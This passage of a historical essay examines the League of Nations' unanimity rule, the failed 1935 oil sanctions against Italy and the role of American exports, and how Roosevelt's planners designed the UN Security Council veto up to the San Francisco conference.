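In September 1931 Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria, a region of northeastern China where Japan already guarded a railway zone. China appealed to the Council under Article 11, which covered threats of war. On 30 September the Council passed a resolution that recorded Japan's promise, which had no deadline, to withdraw its troops into the railway zone as the safety of Japanese residents allowed.

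Japan's troops stayed, and the Council met again in October. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of state, authorised Prentiss Gilbert, the American consul general in Geneva, to sit with the Council if it invited him. Time's *World Waltz* describes how Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, who was presiding, secured the invitation. Kenkichi Yoshizawa of Japan said his government would welcome the United States as a permanent member of the Council but not as a guest for this one dispute, and he invoked the unanimity rule. Briand ruled that an invitation was a matter of procedure, which needed only a majority, and announced that the Council had decided "unanimously, excepting for one vote".

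Gilbert took his seat and, according to a Geneva rumour reported by Time, said nothing. Japan's war minister said the League had exposed its weakness by inviting the Americans.

Briand could not treat the main question as procedural. The draft he put to the Council on 24 October, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Resolution Voted Upon by the Council of the League of Nations* (1931), called on Japan to start withdrawing immediately and to finish before the Council's next meeting, on 16 November. China was to guarantee the safety of Japanese residents in the places the troops left. The two governments would start to negotiate their other disputes directly once the withdrawal was complete.

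The order of these steps mattered greatly to both sides. China's delegate had told the Council that China would discuss nothing "under the pressure of military occupation of her territory", according to U.S. State Department records. Japan wanted to negotiate without a fixed date for withdrawal.

Seán Lester, the Irish delegate, described the vote in a secret report to Dublin two days later. Japan's own draft got one vote. Briand then called the roll on the Council's draft, and Japan voted against it. The other thirteen members voted for it, according to *No Agreement*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. Because Article 11 required unanimity, Lester (1931) concluded in *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe* that the resolution did not bind the parties. In *No Agreement*, Briand attributes the slow progress to the need for unanimity, "including that of the disputing parties".

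If the United States had been a member and voted yes, the result would have been fourteen to one, and the resolution would still have failed.

Lester nevertheless thought that Japan had suffered "a heavy moral defeat" and that the League had already achieved something by making a great power answer to the Council in public. He said the League's prestige would rise enormously if Japan left Manchuria without China having to invoke Article 15, but Japan did not leave.

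### The Assembly's report and Japan's departure

In December 1931 the Council appointed a commission of inquiry under the British peer Lord Lytton. The commission set out for the region in February 1932, according to GPOS's *The League of Nations Starts Its Conciliation Machinery*, an online account of the crisis. It was to gather information, not to draw up a final settlement.

The unanimity rule doesn't fully explain why the inquiry started so late, because Article 5 allowed a majority to appoint committees of investigation. The United States also opposed a League inquiry at first. According to a chronology published by ibiblio, an online archive, Stimson objected to it on 23 September because the Japanese ambassador had convinced him that outside pressure would weaken the civilians in Japan's cabinet.

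In January 1932 China invoked Articles 10 and 15, which changed the voting rule because Japan's vote would no longer count towards unanimity under Article 15. The telegram *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State* reports that the Council's other members met without China and Japan to work out how Articles 11 and 15 could apply at the same time. The dispute then went to the Assembly. On 11 March the Assembly declared that the Covenant applied in full to the dispute and restated the pledge in Article 10, in a resolution reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand.

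On 24 February 1933 the Assembly voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report that found against Japan and included Lytton's proposals for a settlement. The Assembly's president declared the result unanimous because Japan cast the only vote against, and its vote did not count.

Japan gave notice on 27 March that it would leave the League. In its telegram, Japan complained of "gross errors" in the Assembly and said there was no room left for cooperation. The withdrawal took effect two years later.

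Japan's withdrawal gives supporters of great-power vetoes some evidence. Japan stayed in the League while it could block resolutions about Manchuria, and left after the other members condemned it in a report that didn't need its consent. But a veto over the report would have kept Japan in the League by preventing the League from condemning the occupation. Whether that would have been better depends on whether membership would have restrained Japan later. The eighteen months before the report give little reason to think so, since Japan occupied Manchuria while holding a permanent Council seat.

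### How often unanimity stopped the League

Formal vetoes in the Council seem to have been rare. Lester could find no earlier roll-call vote on a draft resolution at a public Council meeting, although the Council had been meeting since January 1920. It held 107 sessions by the end of 1939.

A count of defeated resolutions would understate the effect of the unanimity rule. A president who knows that one member will vote no has little reason to call a vote, and will usually look for wording that the member can accept. On Manchuria, Japan agreed to the September resolution, which had no deadline, and blocked the October resolution, which set one. Japan's power to refuse probably helped keep a deadline out of the September text, but that resolution would not appear in any list of vetoes.

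Scholars studied the problem while the League was still operating. Cromwell Riches published *The unanimity rule and the League of Nations* (Riches 1933) and, in 1940, *Majority Rule in International Organization*, subtitled "A Study of the Trend from Unanimity to Majority Decision".

League members had several ways around a veto. They could call a question procedural, as Briand did with the American invitation, or bring a dispute under Article 15, as China did. A member that disliked a proposal could also abstain and let it pass. Even with permanent seats, the Soviet Union could not stop its own expulsion, and Italy could not stop other members from imposing sanctions in 1935.

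The events after Japan lost its vote are better evidence of how much unanimity mattered. After its 1933 report, the Assembly set up a committee to coordinate members' policies and invited the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which was then a member, to take part. Time's *Crushing Verdict* predicted that unless at least one of them backed the League with actions, Manchuria would probably become "a second Vilna", after the city that Poland had seized in 1920 and kept.

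By 1938 Japan had left the League and no longer had a vote with which to block action against it. It was fighting a much larger war in China and had refused an invitation to accept the duties of a member for the purposes of that dispute. The League of Nations (1938) reported that members were therefore entitled to take the measures in Article 16 against Japan individually, but that for joint action "all elements of co-operation which are necessary are not yet assured".

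## What the League lost by the absence of the United States

Writers often repeat the second line of the League argument, that the League failed largely because the United States was absent. *Why the League of Nations was doomed before it began* (Blakemore, 2020) blames deadlock on a Council where, without the United States, the Allies and the Central Powers had equal votes. This is wrong, because none of the Central Powers had a seat when the Council began work in 1920, and under the unanimity rule it would not have mattered which side had more votes. *A new book argues that our knowledge-based world was built on foundations* (Tufts Now, 2023) disagrees that American absence was to blame, calling it "hardly the reason" that peace failed.

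The absence of the United States could have hurt the League by leaving the huge American economy free to trade with a state under sanctions. It could also have made Britain more reluctant to enforce a blockade, left France without a promised guarantee, and deprived the League of money and authority. The evidence is best on trade, because League members imposed sanctions on Italy, a great power, in 1935.

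### The sanctions on Italy and the goods they left out

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow League member, on 3 October 1935. Fifty members agreed that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. Italy voted against, and Albania, Austria and Hungary abstained, according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*.

The members' sanctions took effect on 18 November. Ristuccia's economic study *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* lists four measures. Members stopped selling arms and lending money to Italy, and they stopped buying almost all Italian goods. They also stopped exporting certain war materials to Italy, but only those that came mainly from League members.

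The first three measures could not end the war quickly, because Italy made its own weapons and the bans on loans and Italian goods would have become decisive only when Italy ran out of gold. The fourth measure left out oil, steel, pig iron, copper and cotton. TWL Ethiopia explains that Italy could buy these from countries outside the League, notably the United States.

League members did give up a good deal of trade. Britain sold Italy 19,098 tons of coal in December 1935, down from 420,373 tons a year earlier, according to the Evening Post's *Effect of Sanctions* (1936).

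The League nearly added oil to the list. The British cabinet approved oil sanctions in principle on 9 October. On 2 November League members discussed Proposal 4A, which would have stopped exports of oil, coal, pig iron and steel, but put off a decision. Press reports later that month, including Papers Past's *American Trade with Italy*, suggested that an oil embargo might start in mid-December. Members dropped Proposal 4A in January 1936 because they thought it would probably not work.

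### American oil exports and the "moral embargo"

The Neutrality Act of 31 August 1935 provided for an embargo on American arms sales to both sides in a war, and President Franklin Roosevelt imposed one after the invasion. The embargo did not cover oil. On 5 October Roosevelt warned Americans that they traded with either side at their own risk, but he did not forbid the trade.

Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, went further in the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, November 15, 1935* (1935). He named oil, copper, trucks, tractors, scrap iron and scrap steel as essential war materials. He said that Americans were exporting much more of them for war purposes, and that this was "directly contrary to the policy of this Government". The policy became known as the "moral embargo" because no law backed it.

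A week later the Italian ambassador complained to Hull that the policy hurt only Italy and would amount to a sanction. Hull's record of the meeting, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State Regarding a Conversation* (1935), shows him carefully keeping his distance from the League. He said the United States had no agreement with Geneva, London or Paris, and that Americans wanted above all to stay out of the war.

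Hansard's *Italy and Abyssinia*, from the official record of the British Parliament, gives monthly figures for American exports of crude oil and liquid petroleum products to Italy:

| Month | 1934 (barrels) | 1935 (barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| August | 54,471 | 249,944 |
| September | 102,442 | 169,236 |
| October | 21,486 | 501,776 |
| November | 94,018 | 596,772 |
| December | 75,674 | 990,485 |
| Total | 348,091 | 2,508,213 |

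Exports over the five months were seven times as high as a year earlier. Shipments to Italy's African colonies, from which it invaded Ethiopia, rose from 44 barrels to 221,643.

The moral embargo had no visible effect at first. Exports to Italy were two-thirds higher in December, the first full month after Hull's statement, than in November. They fell to 572,882 barrels in January, then rose to 1,058,856 in February, according to Hansard (1936). A later answer in Hansard (1936) gives only 170,655 for March, still more than twice the monthly average for late 1934. Hull's appeal may have begun to work by then, or Italy may have filled its storage tanks.

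December's exports came to roughly 135,000 tonnes, nearly half of what Italy used in an average month. In 1934 the United States supplied only 6.6 per cent of Italy's petrol imports, according to Papers Past's *America and Oil Sanctions*. Shipments from Iran between August and October 1935 were well below those of a year earlier, a British minister said in Hansard (1935). Italy seems to have been changing suppliers before any League member stopped selling it oil.

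### Whether an oil embargo would have worked

A League committee of experts studied a possible oil embargo against Italy in February 1936. Gilbert, still the American consul in Geneva, cabled its main findings to Washington. The committee concluded that an embargo by all the members taking part in sanctions would be effective if the United States limited its exports to their normal level before 1935. If members acted without American help, Italy would merely find oil harder to buy and more expensive.

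A ban on carrying oil to Italy had the same weakness. Italy could carry about half of what it needed in its own tankers and hire ships from non-members for the rest. Some League members were also unreliable. Venezuela, a major oil producer, was not applying the existing bans on trade with Italy.

The experts' condition was about American exports. The United States could have met it without joining the League, and joining would not have helped if American companies had kept selling.

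Frank Walters, a League historian and former League official, thought that Italian troops without oil "would have had no choice but to retreat". According to the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that oil sanctions would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week.

Italy's oil stocks make both statements doubtful. The League's experts estimated that Italy had at least 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes in December 1935 and was using 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month in the war zone. If the government had put the army first, these stocks would have supplied it for almost two years. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa, after only seven months of war.

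An embargo would therefore have had to hurt Italy at home until Mussolini gave up. To estimate the damage to industry, Ristuccia modelled Italian demand for crude oil using monthly data from 1930 to 1935. The results depended on what counted as a normal level of American exports. If the United States had sent about 2,000 tonnes a month, its average for the period, Italian industrial output would have fallen by 80 per cent in March 1936. If it had sent 11,415 tonnes, its highest monthly figure, output would have fallen by 28 per cent between March and June. Even then, Mussolini's government could have avoided nearly all of the loss by making oil more expensive relative to labour, so that industry used less of it.

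Ristuccia concluded in this working paper that the League would have failed on its own. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), also considers fuel oil and oil residues and is more optimistic. It concludes that a League embargo could have succeeded if the United States had merely kept its exports of each product at peacetime levels.

The wider range of products probably explains the difference. Italy's recorded supply of crude oil in 1935 was about 236,000 tonnes, while the League's experts put its total petroleum consumption at 3.5 million tonnes, so a model limited to crude oil left out most of what Italy used.

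Both versions find that Italian industry could have survived a coal embargo because Germany would have kept supplying coal. Germany had already left the League and sold Italy about 4.7 million tonnes of coal between November 1935 and June 1936. So American membership would not have closed every gap in the sanctions.

### What Britain and France chose

Britain could have cut Italy's main supply route to East Africa by closing the Suez Canal. According to a historian whom Ristuccia quotes, the British Admiralty thought that closing the canal and imposing a naval blockade would be enough to defeat Italy. Samuel Hoare, the British foreign secretary, and Pierre Laval, the French prime minister, ruled out both measures because of the risk of war with Italy. They agreed to impose economic sanctions "cautiously and in stages" while they looked for a settlement.

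The League meeting on oil, due in late November, did not take place. Hansard's *Written Answers* (1935) records that on 5 December a member of Parliament asked why, and whether the government would stop the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which it owned most of the shares, from supplying Italy. A few days later Hoare and Laval agreed on a peace plan that would have given Italy large parts of Ethiopia. French newspapers published it, the British public was outraged, and Hoare resigned.

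Hoare's successor, Anthony Eden, proposed oil sanctions again on 2 March 1936, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked them. On 7 March German troops entered the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that the Treaty of Versailles had closed to them. Italy took Addis Ababa in May, and on 4 July League members decided to end the sanctions.

Ristuccia blames the failure mainly on Britain and France. They wanted the League to deter Germany, but they also wanted Italy's help in containing Germany. In trying to keep the support of both, they lost it. The possibility that American oil would still reach Italy gave them a good reason to hesitate over an embargo, but it does not explain why they left the Suez Canal open or offered Italy Ethiopian land.

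They also never tested whether the United States would cooperate. Hull had publicly condemned the extra exports in November, before the League dropped Proposal 4A. The Manchester Guardian argued that a League embargo would strengthen the Americans who wanted to stop the trade. Ristuccia believed that Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to join in, but called this a personal opinion.

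### Blockades, the promise to France, and money

Any League blockade would have depended heavily on the British navy. If the United States stayed neutral, British captains would have had to either stop American merchant ships or let them through. Before it entered the First World War, the United States had objected strongly to British interference with its trade.

In 1924 League members drew up the Geneva Protocol, a plan for compulsory arbitration backed by automatic sanctions. According to *American Power and Interwar Internationalism*, a review of books on the period, the United States reacted with hostility. Britain rejected the plan in 1925. Such commitments risked a clash with the American navy, which gave Britain one reason to avoid them.

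That danger seems to have mattered less in 1935. Hoare and Laval feared war with Italy, and Roosevelt's warning to American traders made the United States less likely to fight to protect their shipments. The League had also coerced smaller states without American help. Maiolo and Robson (2025), in *The League of Nations*, credit the threat of sanctions with making Yugoslavia abandon an invasion of Albania in 1921 and with restraining Greece in its conflict with Bulgaria in 1925.

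France lost more directly. In 1919 Britain and the United States promised to defend France against a German attack, and in return France gave up its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany. The Senate never approved the American promise, and the British one depended on it, so both lapsed. Without these guarantees France had more reason to value Italy as a partner against Germany, which helps explain Laval's caution in 1935.

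The promise to France, however, was made in a separate treaty. On Lodge's terms, the United States could have joined the League and still refused to defend France.

American absence also weakened the League's authority. The United States had the world's largest economy and had lent its wartime allies more than ten billion dollars. The historian Adam Tooze describes its power after the war as an "absent presence" that other governments had to take into account but could not rely on. Its absence left Britain to lead the League.

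As a non-member, the United States paid no regular contribution to the League, but American money and experts still reached it. In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $100,000 to support the League's economic department, which moved to Princeton, New Jersey. Maiolo and Robson conclude that American non-membership "was hardly a gap at all" because Americans were so involved in the League's technical work. This is convincing for economic research or health, but technical cooperation could not stop oil shipments to Italy.

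### Great powers that joined late or left

The United States was not the only great power outside the League. The table shows membership at the end of each year and counts a state as outside once it had given notice to leave.

| Years | Great powers inside | Great powers outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1925 | Britain, France, Italy, Japan | Germany, Soviet Union, United States |
| 1926–1932 | Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan | Soviet Union, United States |
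| 1933 | Britain, France, Italy | Germany, Japan, Soviet Union, United States |
| 1934–1936 | Britain, France, Italy, Soviet Union | Germany, Japan, United States |
| 1937–1938 | Britain, France, Soviet Union | Germany, Italy, Japan, United States |
| 1939–1945 | Britain, France | Germany, Italy, Japan, Soviet Union, United States |

No more than five of the seven great powers belonged to the League at once, and membership did not make them peaceful. Japan was a member when it occupied Manchuria, Italy when it invaded Ethiopia, and the Soviet Union when it attacked Finland. If the United States had joined, the League would have had another powerful member to oppose these attacks, but deterring each attacker would still have depended on its expecting the other members to act.

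The League's connection to the treaty that punished Germany caused a different problem. Maiolo and Robson argue that the League's main purpose was to preserve the control that the victors, including the United States, had over the world's wealth and weapons. That may be too sweeping, since small states also used the League for their own ends. But a government that wanted to overturn the settlement had good reason to distrust an organization that defended it. American membership would have made the League look even more like a club of the victors.

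### Whether American membership would have changed the outcome

Historians disagree about how much American membership would have mattered. John Milton Cooper, who wrote a detailed history of the Senate fight, thinks Wilson's opponents were wrong and that his defeat did the world great harm. According to Kennedy, in *Four new takes on Wilson, World War I*, Tooze suggests that American failure to engage undermined the postwar order. But the United States could have engaged without joining the League, for example by lowering tariffs, easing the terms on war debts or making a promise to France.

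Eloranta (2011), in *Why did the League of Nations fail?*, points to the League's failure to give members alliance-style security guarantees and to achieve disarmament. On this view, American membership would have helped most if it had come with a firm commitment to defend others. The Senate majority that was willing to join in 1920 had explicitly refused to make that commitment.

Susan Pedersen questions how much of the League's history can be called a failure. She accepts that people remember it as "a security system that didn't work", according to the History News Network's *Columbia professor Susan Pedersen wins prize*. But her work also examines how the League supervised former German and Ottoman territories and helped to spread international norms. The claim that American absence doomed the League is a claim about its security work.

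Wertheim (2019) writes in *Instrumental Internationalism* that American officials who planned the postwar order saw the League as an abject failure, "and not only because America kept out". They thought it had relied too much on public opinion and too little on armed force.

The strongest argument that American membership would have made a difference concerns oil. As a member, the United States would have had a duty under Article 16 to cut off trade with Italy, and the League would have had less reason to leave oil off its sanctions list. But under Lodge's reservations, Congress would have had to agree to trade sanctions. The Congress of 1935 had just passed the Neutrality Act to keep the country out of foreign wars, and it might have accepted a limit on exports to both sides more readily than a sanction against one.

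Ristuccia's counterfactual changes one thing and has records to draw on, so it can estimate how much Italian industry would have lost with less oil, though not whether Mussolini would then have withdrawn. If the United States had joined in 1920, far more would have been different by 1935, and Italian oil data can't be used to estimate those differences. France might have felt safer, Britain might have risked closing the canal, and Mussolini might never have invaded. Or Congress might have grown tired of the League and pulled the United States out.

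## How Roosevelt's planners came to the great-power veto, 1939–1945

In 1940 the American officials who later designed the UN doubted that the United States could ever join a body like the League, and in 1941 they preferred to police the world with Britain. By the end of 1943 they had drafted a plan for a world organization in which four great powers would decide when to use force. The American and Soviet governments both wanted a veto, but they then argued for more than a year about whether a great power could use it in its own disputes.

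### From a partnership with Britain to a world organization

Wilson warned in 1919 that without Article 10 the League would be little more than a debating society. Haynes and Ignatieff record in *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations* that by 1935 Roosevelt was calling it "nothing more than a debating society, and a poor one at that". They also quote the State Department's official planning history of 1949, which described the outbreak of war in 1939 as proof that the League's efforts and all others "had utterly failed" and said officials had to think out "the lessons of that experience".

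The State Department's first planning committee met at the start of 1940. Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, told it that American membership in anything like the League was "probably impossible". The members imagined a European body with its own air force and no unanimity rule, while the United States kept to the Americas. The committee broke up after Germany overran western Europe that spring.

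The Council on Foreign Relations then did most of the planning for the department. Its experts wanted the United States and Britain to keep order together after the war, and Wertheim shows that Roosevelt thought much the same. In August 1941 Roosevelt and Churchill drew up the Atlantic Charter, a joint statement of aims. Churchill proposed a reference to an "effective international organization", and Roosevelt struck it out. According to Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, Roosevelt said that nothing could be more futile than bringing back a body like the League's Assembly.

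The public response changed the planners' minds. The Council's experts thought the Atlantic Charter "fell like a dead duck" in Congress and the country, and they warned the State Department that joint policing by two countries could look imperialistic. An organization that gave every country a seat would be easier to defend at home.

### Taking the veto away from small states, March 1942

After Pearl Harbor, Welles led a new State Department committee. On 7 March 1942 he told its members to assume that there would be a world organization, though they had hardly discussed its form. Two weeks later they agreed that the United States should set it up before the war ended, because Americans might lose interest afterwards.

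On 28 March the planners sketched what became the Security Council. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps China or France would make the decisions. Four or five small states might sit with them in rotation, but without the veto that every member of the League Council had held. Berle objected that this sounded like the "sterile intellectual mold" of the League. The geographer Isaiah Bowman assured him that the great powers would keep control behind the scenes. Welles said they needed "a sop for the smaller states".

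That summer the planners also dropped the League's standing obligations, such as Articles 10 and 16, which committed members in advance. The great powers on the new council would instead decide, case by case, what threatened the peace and what to do about it.

This mattered as much as the voting rule. If a member's duty to act comes only from the council's decisions, a veto over those decisions protects that member almost completely from having to act against its will. A veto in the League would not have given the United States that protection.

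Roosevelt still needed persuading, because he preferred what he called the "Four Policemen": the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. According to an extract from Stanley Meisler's history of the UN, published by Grove Atlantic, the policemen would work from a station house run by an international organization, which would draw its strength from their unity. In January 1943 Welles spent two hours showing Roosevelt that an organization open to every country could leave the four in control. By March Roosevelt was telling Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, that the four would make the important decisions and the small countries would meet once a year or so to "blow off steam".

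### A lesson learned, or a plan for American leadership

The older story, already familiar during the war, is that Americans saw what their absence had done to the League and resolved not to repeat the mistake. A June 1944 newspaper in Papers Past called the League's lack of American representation "a fatal defect" and said that Roosevelt and Hull were negotiating with the Senate to avoid a repetition. Haynes and Ignatieff write that Roosevelt saw American willingness to join and lead as the essential difference between the League and the United Nations.

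Wertheim argues instead that the planners first decided that the United States should be the world's leading military power, and only then adopted a world organization as a way to make Americans accept that role. They valued the organization as a tool and said so in private.

The minutes are good evidence for this because the planners were speaking in private. They are weaker evidence about Hull, who took control of the planning after Welles resigned in August 1943. Campbell's *Masquerade Peace* (1973) describes Hull as pursuing an idealistic, Wilsonian programme alongside Roosevelt's more pragmatic diplomacy. The two accounts also overlap, since the planners had learned to fear American opinion from the defeat of 1920.

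They differ more over the veto's purpose. In the League argument, a new body offers great powers a veto so that they will join. But the officials who met in March 1942 worked for a great power and were designing the body themselves. They assumed the United States would keep its freedom to refuse, and spent their time working out how to take the veto away from everyone else without driving away the small states.

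### The plan of December 1943

Leo Pasvolsky, an economist who advised Hull, directed the drafting that followed. On 29 December 1943 Hull sent Roosevelt an outline, printed in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*. It proposed an executive council on which the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China would sit indefinitely, alongside members elected each year.

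Most decisions would need two-thirds of the council. For the most serious ones, such as imposing a settlement or using force, the drafters could not agree on a rule and offered two. One required all four permanent members to agree. The other required three of the four, and the drafters listed three ways of treating a permanent member that did not vote with the majority:

- The decision would bind it anyway.
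- The decision would bind it if it had abstained, but not if it had voted no.
- The decision would not bind it in either case.

A member that was not bound by a decision was still forbidden to obstruct it. Suppose the United States, Britain and China vote to use force against an aggressor and the Soviet Union votes no. Under the unanimity option, the council cannot act. Under the three-quarters rule with either of the last two provisions, the other three go ahead, and the Soviet Union sends no troops but must not obstruct them.

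So the planners had a written rule that would have kept American soldiers out of a war the United States opposed without letting the United States stop other countries from fighting it. They did not pursue it, and the American draft for the next round of talks required the permanent members to be unanimous.

Under either option, a state directly involved in a dispute would have had no vote on it. Welles had insisted on this earlier in 1943, saying that the United States could not allow any power that turned aggressor "to veto action against itself". Hull acknowledged in his covering note that the whole plan assumed the four powers would not go to war with one another, and that each would keep enough forces and be willing to use them. Roosevelt initialled it "OK FDR" on 3 February 1944.

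### Congress and Hull's talks with senators

By then Congress had committed itself in principle to joining an international organization. On 21 September 1943 the House of Representatives voted 360 to 29 for the Fulbright Resolution, which favoured American participation in international machinery strong enough to keep the peace. The Senate passed the Connally Resolution on 5 November by 85 votes to 5. It restated the constitutional requirement that two-thirds of the senators present consent to any treaty creating such an organization. Neither resolution specified a voting rule for the organization.

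Wilson had brought the Senate a finished treaty, but Hull consulted senators before he approached the Allies. The Spectator's *America's Approach to the Problem* (1944) reported on 1 June that he had finished talks with eight senators and was ready to open discussions with Britain, the Soviet Union and China. He planned more meetings with the leaders of both parties. Papers Past's *World Security Organisation* reports that in September he called in two Republicans, Joseph Ball and Harold Burton, and that within days both spoke in the Senate for the American plan.

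Hull wrote in his memoirs that the United States would not have stayed in the United Nations for a day without its veto. He was defending his own work, but his claim matches what his department told Roosevelt during the planning.

The public campaign was much larger. The State Department set up a division for public liaison in February 1944, and the government distributed about 2.1 million educational publications through more than four hundred citizens' groups, by Haynes and Ignatieff's count. John Dickey, who ran the campaign, wanted people to argue over the details early. Once there was a treaty, he advised, the department should reduce the matter to one choice: "Are you for or against this treaty now?" In 1919 the fight over reservations had started after the signing, when changes were hardest to make.

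### What the Soviet Union had learned from the League

*A League of Their Own* (Roberts 2019) reports that Soviet planners blamed the League's failure on disunity among the great powers and weakness towards aggressors. American absence hardly figured in their reasoning.

The Soviet Union had not always favoured unanimity. After the League's sanctions failed to save Ethiopia, the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, proposed that three-quarters of the League Council should be able to impose mandatory sanctions. This would have ended the individual veto, but the League did not adopt the proposal. In December 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union, which had no vote to prevent it.

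Four years later the Soviet position had reversed. On 16 December 1943, two weeks before Hull sent Roosevelt his outline, the diplomat Boris Shtein drafted a plan for a council of the same four powers that would act only unanimously. Litvinov's commission on the postwar order worried that other states might turn the assembly against the Soviet Union. One member, Solomon Lozovsky, expected Britain and the United States to form a bloc after the war.

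This fear was reasonable, because the United States and Britain could expect support from other members of any council, while the Soviet Union in 1945 could not. Although a rule that let the majority act against a permanent member would have applied to all of them equally, in practice it would have threatened only the Soviet Union.

Stalin had liked the idea of great-power policing ever since Roosevelt described it to Vyacheslav Molotov, Litvinov's successor, in 1942. He was less sure about a single world body, and at the Tehran conference in November 1943 he suggested separate organizations for Europe and the Far East. Roosevelt replied that Congress would never agree to join a purely European one, and Stalin gave way.

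### Deadlock at Dumbarton Oaks

American, British and Soviet diplomats met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from 21 August to 28 September 1944. The Americans and British then held separate talks with China, because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to negotiate alongside a country that was.

All four governments accepted that the permanent members should have a veto in most cases. Robert James stresses this in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* because many later accounts describe a reluctant United States giving in to Stalin. The governments disagreed about whether a permanent member should vote on a dispute to which it was a party. The Americans, British and Chinese wanted it to abstain, but the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had strict instructions to protect the veto in every case.

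Roosevelt tried to win Gromyko over in person. According to the diary of Edward Stettinius, who led the American delegation, Stettinius handed Roosevelt a draft cable to Stalin while Gromyko was there. The draft appealed to the American tradition that parties to a dispute never vote in their own case, and said that American opinion would not support a plan that broke it. Stalin answered that the council had to work by "agreement and unanimity", and on 13 September Gromyko rejected a compromise that the three staffs had written.

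Eight days later, *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt* listed five open points and identified this one as the most worrying. When the governments published their proposals in October, they noted that they were still considering the voting procedure.

### The Yalta formula

Under the solution that the Charter later adopted, a permanent member that was party to a dispute would abstain from votes on settling it peacefully but keep its veto over enforcement.

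A State Department draft of 27 October 1944 already recommended this arrangement, and Hiss circulated it to colleagues for comment (*The Special Assistant to the Director of the Office of Special Political*). If Britain and the Soviet Union refused, the draft advised Roosevelt to accept a complete veto "reluctantly" and as a temporary measure, with either a fixed term of years or a requirement that the council reconsider it after some time. The Charter included neither limit.

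The proposals differed in what a permanent member could block alone:

| Proposal | Peaceful settlement of its own dispute | Force against itself | Force against another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull's plan, December 1943 | No | No | Yes under one option, no under the other |
| British position at Dumbarton Oaks | No | No | Yes |
| Soviet position at Dumbarton Oaks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American draft of October 1944, and the Yalta formula | No | Yes | Yes |

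Roosevelt proposed the compromise to Stalin in December. Stalin refused on the 27th, arguing that small states could use any exception to the veto to set the great powers against each other.

Roosevelt himself had begun to see attractions in a wider veto. Pasvolsky wrote in a memorandum of 8 January 1945, cited by James, that Roosevelt was "still worrying" about what would happen if the Security Council took up a controversy between the United States and Mexico and the United States could not vote. In *Recommended Action on Points Which Must Be Decided at The Three-Power Meeting*, Pasvolsky nevertheless advised sticking to the compromise. The State Department warned Roosevelt in a memorandum of 2 February 1945 that Latin American and other small states would be disillusioned if a great power could veto discussion.

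On the first evening at Yalta, Churchill leaned towards the Soviet position, and Eden argued against him in front of the Americans. Two days later Churchill supported the compromise, which Britain had good reason to like because its empire included many disputed possessions. He gave Hong Kong as an example. If China asked for the colony back, Britain would lose its vote on how to settle the matter, but it could veto any attempt to make it comply.

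Stalin reminded the others that the League had expelled the Soviet Union and asked what would prevent another expulsion. On 7 February Molotov accepted the formula. Historians have suggested that Stalin agreed to it in exchange for extra Soviet seats in the General Assembly, or that he did not fully understand it. Roberts thinks it more likely that Stalin cared most about keeping the three powers together for fifty years and conceded a point that mattered to his partners. The Soviet Union was also giving up very little, because it would still have a veto over enforcement.

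### Why the United States wanted a veto

American officials gave three reasons for a veto: the Senate would demand it, the Soviet Union would insist on it, and other countries' votes should never commit American forces.

The planners' concern about the Senate was sincere. "Our very biggest problem may be at home", Bowman told Welles's committee in 1942, and someone said something similar at almost every meeting. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate". But officials were less reliable judges of what Americans would accept. In September 1944 they prepared to tell Stalin that the public would reject a plan that let a state vote in its own case. Seven weeks later, in the October draft, they judged that the public would accept such a plan if it was temporary.

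Soviet pressure explains less of the veto than people often suppose. Hull's plan included a rule of great-power unanimity eight months before Gromyko joined the talks at Dumbarton Oaks. The Soviet Union's refusal to abstain helps explain why a permanent member can veto the use of force against itself, since Hull's plan had ruled that out and the Americans changed their position after the deadlock. But Roosevelt's worry about Mexico suggests that he needed little persuading even on this point. The journalist James Reston thought that the Soviet government and the American Senate had both opposed a weaker veto, and that "no group of nations can withstand such a coalition".

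Of the planners' reasons for the veto, the wish to control American forces has the clearest support in their own papers. The October draft listed this control as an advantage of the preferred rule. Stettinius wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff to clear the draft first, but the Defense Department later reported that apparently nobody had consulted them. This reason was also hard to separate from concern about the Senate, which had cared more about troops than about anything else in the Covenant.

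On its own, the American absence from the League justifies only a right to stay out. The drafters of December 1943 wrote two versions of that right, and neither let the United States stop others from fighting. Explaining a full veto also requires the belief that the organization could not safely act against a great power at all. Stettinius defended the veto on this ground in a May 1945 broadcast, arguing that if a great power turned aggressor, voting would not matter because the organization would already have failed (The Spectator, 1945). Senator Tom Connally, later summarizing the American position, told the UN that a decision against the determined opposition of permanent members "would mean war, not peace" (Papers Past).

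### The smaller states at San Francisco

Delegates from about fifty countries met in San Francisco on 25 April 1945 to turn the proposals into a charter. Roosevelt had died two weeks earlier. He had put Connally, a Democrat, and Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican, on the American delegation, so two of the senators who would vote on the treaty helped negotiate it.

Smaller states attacked the veto as a breach of the equality that the Allies had promised them. Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, led them but opposed only part of the veto. He accepted one "in a shooting-match", because the great powers would have to do the shooting, but objected to "a veto on a talking match". At various points he suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion, or sending a vetoed matter to a regional body.

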